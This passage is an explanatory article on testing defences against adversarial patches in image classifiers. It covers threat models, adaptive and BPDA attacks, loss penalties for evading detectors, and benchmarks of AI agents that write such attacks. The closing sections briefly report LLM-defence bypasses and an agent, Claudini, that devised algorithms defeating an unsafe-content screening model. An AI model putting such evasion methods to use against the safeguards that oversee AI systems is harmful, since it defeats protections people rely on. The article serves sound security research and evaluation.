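The tester should write down the attacker's goal, powers and knowledge before running anything. Carlini and colleagues recommend this because a scientific claim must be open to refutation. For example, a tester can check the claim that no patch of 42 by 42 pixels at the border can cause a wrong label, even if the attacker knows every setting. Claiming only that the defence "resists patches" is not enough, because that is trivially false if a patch may cover the whole picture, and impossible to refute if the defender can dismiss each successful patch afterwards as too large or too unusual.

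Gradient smoothing needed a harder test. Naseer and colleagues' adaptive attack was targeted, meaning it had to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random. Athalye and colleagues point out that this goal suits a paper that proposes an attack, because it is harder for the attacker, but that a paper that proposes a defence should show that the attacker cannot cause any error at all. They add that on ImageNet an untargeted attack, which can aim for any wrong label, may succeed only by making the classifier confuse two similar breeds of dog, so there is a case for reporting both kinds of attack.

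The threat model also applies to later attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attack that exceeds the stated limits is useful research but does not break the defence. By this standard, Chiang and colleagues broke both defences with small square patches, but adversarial clothing did not break gradient smoothing, and Hayes's scattered pixels did not refute the claim about small confined patches.

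The next step is to measure accuracy on clean images. Carlini and colleagues argue that when attacks are very rare and their consequences mild, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. For a method that rejects suspicious inputs, they recommend a curve showing how clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold. The same kind of curve would be useful for the watermarking defence, because its area threshold determines how many patches it misses and how many ordinary objects it blacks out. Hayes reported results for one group of settings on one classifier. Curves for several classifiers would have shown how much the loss of clean accuracy could vary. Naseer and colleagues later found that the defence lowered the clean accuracy of Inception v3 by about 23 percentage points.

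The tester then attacks the model without the defence. If the attack fails there, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works. Naseer and colleagues made this comparison, and their attack worked well on the undefended classifier. This shows that the attack can fool the classifier, but not that it can get past the defence.

Carlini and colleagues suggest also trying a new attack on deliberately broken models, which is easy with gradient smoothing. When the smoothing factor λ is zero, the defence does nothing, so the attack should succeed as often as it does without a defence. The tester can then raise λ in small steps and run two attacks at each step, one that treats the defence as the identity function when computing gradients and one that uses its true derivative. If the first attack starts to fail at a much lower λ than the second, the identity approximation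 is at fault. In 2018, this test would have shown whether attacks failed because the defence was strong or because their search was weak.

### Turning the assumption into an attack

Every detect-and-remove defence assumes something about patches, and the tester's main task is to look for a patch that violates the assumption. Gradient smoothing assumes that at least some blocks of a patch have a mean rescaled gradient g above 0.1. An attacker can build this into the loss to be minimised:

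total loss = attack loss + w · Σ max(0, mean g of the block − 0.1)

The sum runs over the blocks that touch the patch, and w is the penalty's weight. Once every block is below the threshold, the penalty is zero and the attacker can concentrate on fooling the classifier.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends a consistent loss, one for which a better value always means a stronger attack. A penalty on all contrast does not give one. Suppose a plain grey patch has an attack loss of 5 and a mean g of 0, while a harmful patch has an attack loss of 0.5 and a mean g of 0.08. With a penalty of 100 times the mean g, the totals are 5 for the grey patch and 8.5 for the harmful one, so even a perfect optimiser would choose the grey patch, even though it does not fool the model. The penalty above adds nothing to either loss, because the harmful patch was already smooth enough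 to escape the defence. The totals are then 5 and 0.5, and the optimiser chooses the harmful patch.

For the watermarking defence, the corresponding penalty would apply to dense clusters in the saliency map. Hayes avoided clusters by spreading the pixels out, which did not show whether a small solid patch could avoid them too. An attack with this penalty would have tested this.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* recommends attacking the complete defence with an ordinary loss first, and adding terms to the loss only if they are needed, because simple attacks are easier to diagnose when they fail. Chiang and colleagues broke gradient smoothing this way. Scheurer and colleagues had to add a penalty because their defence had blackened so much of the patch that the loss gradient there was zero.

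Attacking the complete defence means computing gradients through each of its steps. Where a step has no useful derivative, the tester has to choose a stand-in and justify it, and a simple check helps with this. Let L be the loss of the defended model, v the estimated loss gradient, d the direction of a step and α its size. The tester compares the actual change in the loss with the predicted one:

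r = [ L(x + αd) − L(x) ] / [ α · (v · d) ]

For a correct gradient and a very small step, r is close to 1. If r is often negative, the attack is moving in the wrong direction. The same comparison works on the defence's output alone. In the earlier example of a bright pixel next to a darker one, with the identity as the stand-in, brightening the pixel by 0.01 should raise the defence's output by 0.01, but the output falls by about 0.016, so r is about −1.6. A few such measurements inside a noisy patch would have given Naseer and colleagues reason to doubt their stand-in.

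An attack can succeed even when r is bad. Inside the area that the watermarking defence blacks out, a small step usually leaves the loss unchanged, so r is zero. The identity still worked as a stand-in there because the hidden changes eventually altered the mask. The check shows where a stand-in is wrong, but the tester still has to try others.

### Checking that the attack works

An attack should succeed more often as the patch grows, and should reach 100 per cent success when the patch covers the whole picture. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate across the full range of patch sizes. At full coverage, a targeted attack on gradient smoothing should succeed at least about seven times in ten, because the attacker can replace the picture with a photograph of the target class, and a classifier with this defence labels about seven in ten clean photographs correctly. An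 optimised attack that does worse than this is faulty. Naseer and colleagues gave adaptive results for only one patch size, so readers could not check whether the attack improved as the patch grew.

The number of steps needs a similar test. If doubling it noticeably raises the success rate, the attacker stopped too early. The 100-step adaptive test of DiffPAD is an obvious candidate for this check. However, an unchanged success rate shows only that the search has stopped making progress. An attack that follows the wrong derivative can stay at the same success rate for thousands of steps, so this test alone might not have revealed the problem with gradient smoothing.

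Trying a different kind of attack is a better way to detect misleading gradients. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that transfers adversarial images from a similar model. If either does better than an attack with full access, the gradients are probably misleading. For gradient smoothing, a version of the gradient-free PatchAttack limited to the same small square would have been a fair check.

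There was a similar warning sign in the tests of the watermarking defence. Hayes found that optimising a patch directly against the defended classifier did not work, while untargeted patches made without knowledge of the defence still caused many errors. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because they can always use the patch they would have made without the extra knowledge. But the two attacks had different goals, so a tester would have had to repeat them with the same goal before comparing them.

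After running several attacks, the tester should count an image as safe only if the model labels it correctly under all of them. Suppose the model labels 50 of 100 images correctly under one attack and 60 under another, but only 30 under both. Robust accuracy is then at most 30 per cent. Reporting only the stronger attack would give 50 per cent, although a real attacker could choose whichever attack works on each image.

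### Why passing is weak evidence

Following all this advice does not make a defence safe. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet its attacks used only well-known techniques and got past all thirteen defences it examined, and the developers of all but one defence agreed that the attacks worked.

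One frequent mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Naseer and colleagues' use of BPDA with the identity function is an example.

A little probability shows how much depends on the tester. Let p be the share of proposed defences that are really robust, and s the chance that a tester breaks one that is not. If robust defences always pass, then

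P(robust | passed) = p / [ p + (1 − p)(1 − s) ]

How strongly surviving an attack suggests that a defence is robust depends on how often the tester breaks weak defences. Suppose one proposed defence in ten is robust. If a careless tester breaks only a fifth of the weak ones, surviving the test raises the probability that a defence is robust from 10 to 12 per cent. If the tester breaks nine in ten of the weak ones, it raises the probability to 53 per cent.

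Nobody knows the true value of p. If a fifth of defences like the thirteen had been robust, the chance of breaking all thirteen would have been about 5 per cent (0.8¹³), so the real share was probably lower. This estimate is rough because the thirteen were chosen to illustrate different ideas, not sampled at random. Defences of language models have shown the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve of them, most with a success rate above 90 per cent, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

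The person who designs a defence usually runs the first attack on it and has little reason to want that attack to succeed. Carlini and colleagues note that after months of work, designers are tempted to take a failed attack as confirmation that the defence works, when the attack may contain a mistake. They ask designers to try as hard as they can at this point to show that the defence fails. Hayes did some of this and published a successful bypass in the same paper as the defence.

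Outsiders also have weak incentives to test a defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers do not usually count breaking one defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more at once. Chiang and colleagues published their attack on the 2018 defences in a paper that was mainly about a new defence.

The work is also tedious. When Athalye and colleagues studied the defences of ICLR 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues later collected 211 defence papers with public code, but most of the programs still would not run after a few hours of effort. A defence can therefore remain unbroken for years because nobody has been able to get it to run. For this reason, the 2019 checklist recommends releasing the code and trained models, preferably with a single command that runs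 the whole defence on a given image.

### How overturned results persist

Researchers can keep repeating the original claim for a defence even after someone breaks the defence. The 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues still ranks gradient smoothing as the most resistant to BPDA, but it does not mention the attack by Chiang and colleagues or include their paper among its 152 references. (The list does include a paper by a different Chiang, on another defence.) The survey also omits the paper that introduced BPDA and both of the later guides to testing.

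The survey says that defences without proofs are susceptible to adaptive attackers, but only in general terms, in its discussion of certified defences. A reader who looks up gradient smoothing finds no warning. The survey's table gives the defence's best performance as 70.90 per cent on ImageNet, the accuracy Naseer and colleagues measured against patches made without knowledge of the defence. Elsewhere the survey reports that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1 per cent of ImageNet images. Someone comparing the two numbers could easily prefer gradient smoothing, although its figure describes one particular attack and PatchCleanser's holds for every patch of the permitted size.

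Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model, is another case. Athalye and colleagues partly bypassed it in 2018, reducing its accuracy on handwritten digits to 55 per cent, and showed that the principle behind it gave no protection against an ideal attack. The survey still describes it as consistently effective against various attacks.

Surveys that summarise each defence from its own paper will tend to repeat claims that later attacks have disproved, because a paper cannot include an attack published after it. A search for recent results can seem to confirm these claims. For example, Chen and Wei tested gradient smoothing against adaptive attacks after 2020 and failed to break it, as did Cheng and Wang. But one successful attack within the threat model is enough to show that a defence is broken, however many other attacks fail. In their checklist, Carlini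 and colleagues advise researchers to check that a defence has not been broken before comparing their own with it, and to explain any disagreement with earlier results. Survey writers can make the same check by searching the papers that cite each defence for attacks on it.

### Automating the attack

Attacks that take less effort to write would help with both the lack of incentive and the tedium. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences. An AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it is a different kind of automation. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well language models do this. It contains 51 defences from real research code and 24 that a self-study course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent breaks a defence if its attack reduces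 accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images.

The table gives the share of defences broken, from the final version of the paper by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025).

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models were almost equally good at the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Both are well behind the models of late 2026, so agents would probably score higher now.

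In the first version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues split the task into four steps and recorded where agents got stuck. An agent had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack to see whether the gradient was useful, and then extend this to an iterative attack. The best agent at the time completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It failed most often at the first step, running the code, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow.

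The later failures resemble those of human testers. One agent left a difficult step unchanged but wrote its own gradient for it, which was the sum of the input pixels. This gave the attack a gradient to follow, but one that was useless for finding adversarial images. The agent never found the cause when a gradient existed but did not help the attack. Giving the agents the published attack on a defence did not significantly help them either.

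Agent attacks cost between about 50 cents and 4 dollars per defence, so a journal or conference could afford to run them on every submission. A successful attack would be valuable because anyone can check the adversarial images, but a failed one would be much weaker evidence. If one defence in ten is robust and the agent breaks 37 per cent of the others, surviving the attack raises the probability that a defence is robust from 10 to about 15 per cent. The agent's true success rate on breakable defences may be higher, because some of the 51 defences in the benchmark may be robust. The benchmark also covers only faint changes to the whole image, so it does not show how well agents attack patch defences.

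*Claudini* (2026) describes an AI agent that designs, tests and improves algorithms for attacking language models. Against a model that screens messages for unsafe content, the agent's best algorithms succeeded on up to 80 per cent of test requests, compared with 47.5 per cent for the strongest existing method.

### Attackers who do not know about the defence

One objection is that many real attackers are much weaker. Someone may download a ready-made patch, print it and stick it to a sign without knowing what software the camera uses. The 2020 results on adaptive attacks don't apply to such a person, and a defence that stops most downloaded patches is worth having if it has few drawbacks.

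Carlini and colleagues see no justification for research on attackers who are unaware of the defence. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had tested some of the ten detection methods they examined against such attackers, but only to show that several failed even then. They now regret not making that purpose clear and discourage others from citing their paper in support of this threat model. The 2019 guidance also gives a reason for worst-case tests that applies even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, whereas an adaptive search may find it.

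Carlini and colleagues' rejection of tests against unaware attackers seems too strong for someone running a camera system, as opposed to someone proposing a new defence. They accept that a test should reflect its purpose, and that a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car. A test against unaware attackers can support the narrow claim that a given defence stopped a given share of certain existing patches on a given model. It can also rule a defence out, since one that fails this test will not withstand stronger attackers.

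The narrow claim can become outdated even if no attacker ever learns of the defence. Attackers began smoothing their patches to make them print well, which also weakened gradient smoothing. The claim also depends on how many attackers adapt. In Chiang and colleagues' results for the smallest patch, accuracy with gradient smoothing was 78 per cent against attacks designed without knowledge of the defence and 14 per cent against attacks designed with it. At those rates, accuracy on attacked images would be 62 per cent if a quarter of the attackers adapted and 46 per cent if half did. That share can rise suddenly, because one person can design a patch for many others to print.

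Researchers can serve both kinds of reader by reporting results for attackers who do not know the defence alongside results for adaptive attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) does this for AI agents that view web-shop pages. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0 per cent with JPEG compression and 39.6 per cent with added random noise. Adaptive attacks reduced these figures to 8.3 and 12.1 per cent. With only 60 cases the margins of error are wide, but for each defence the two ranges do not overlap. An operator who expects only ready-made attacks can use the first pair of figures, as long as researchers report the second pair alongside it.
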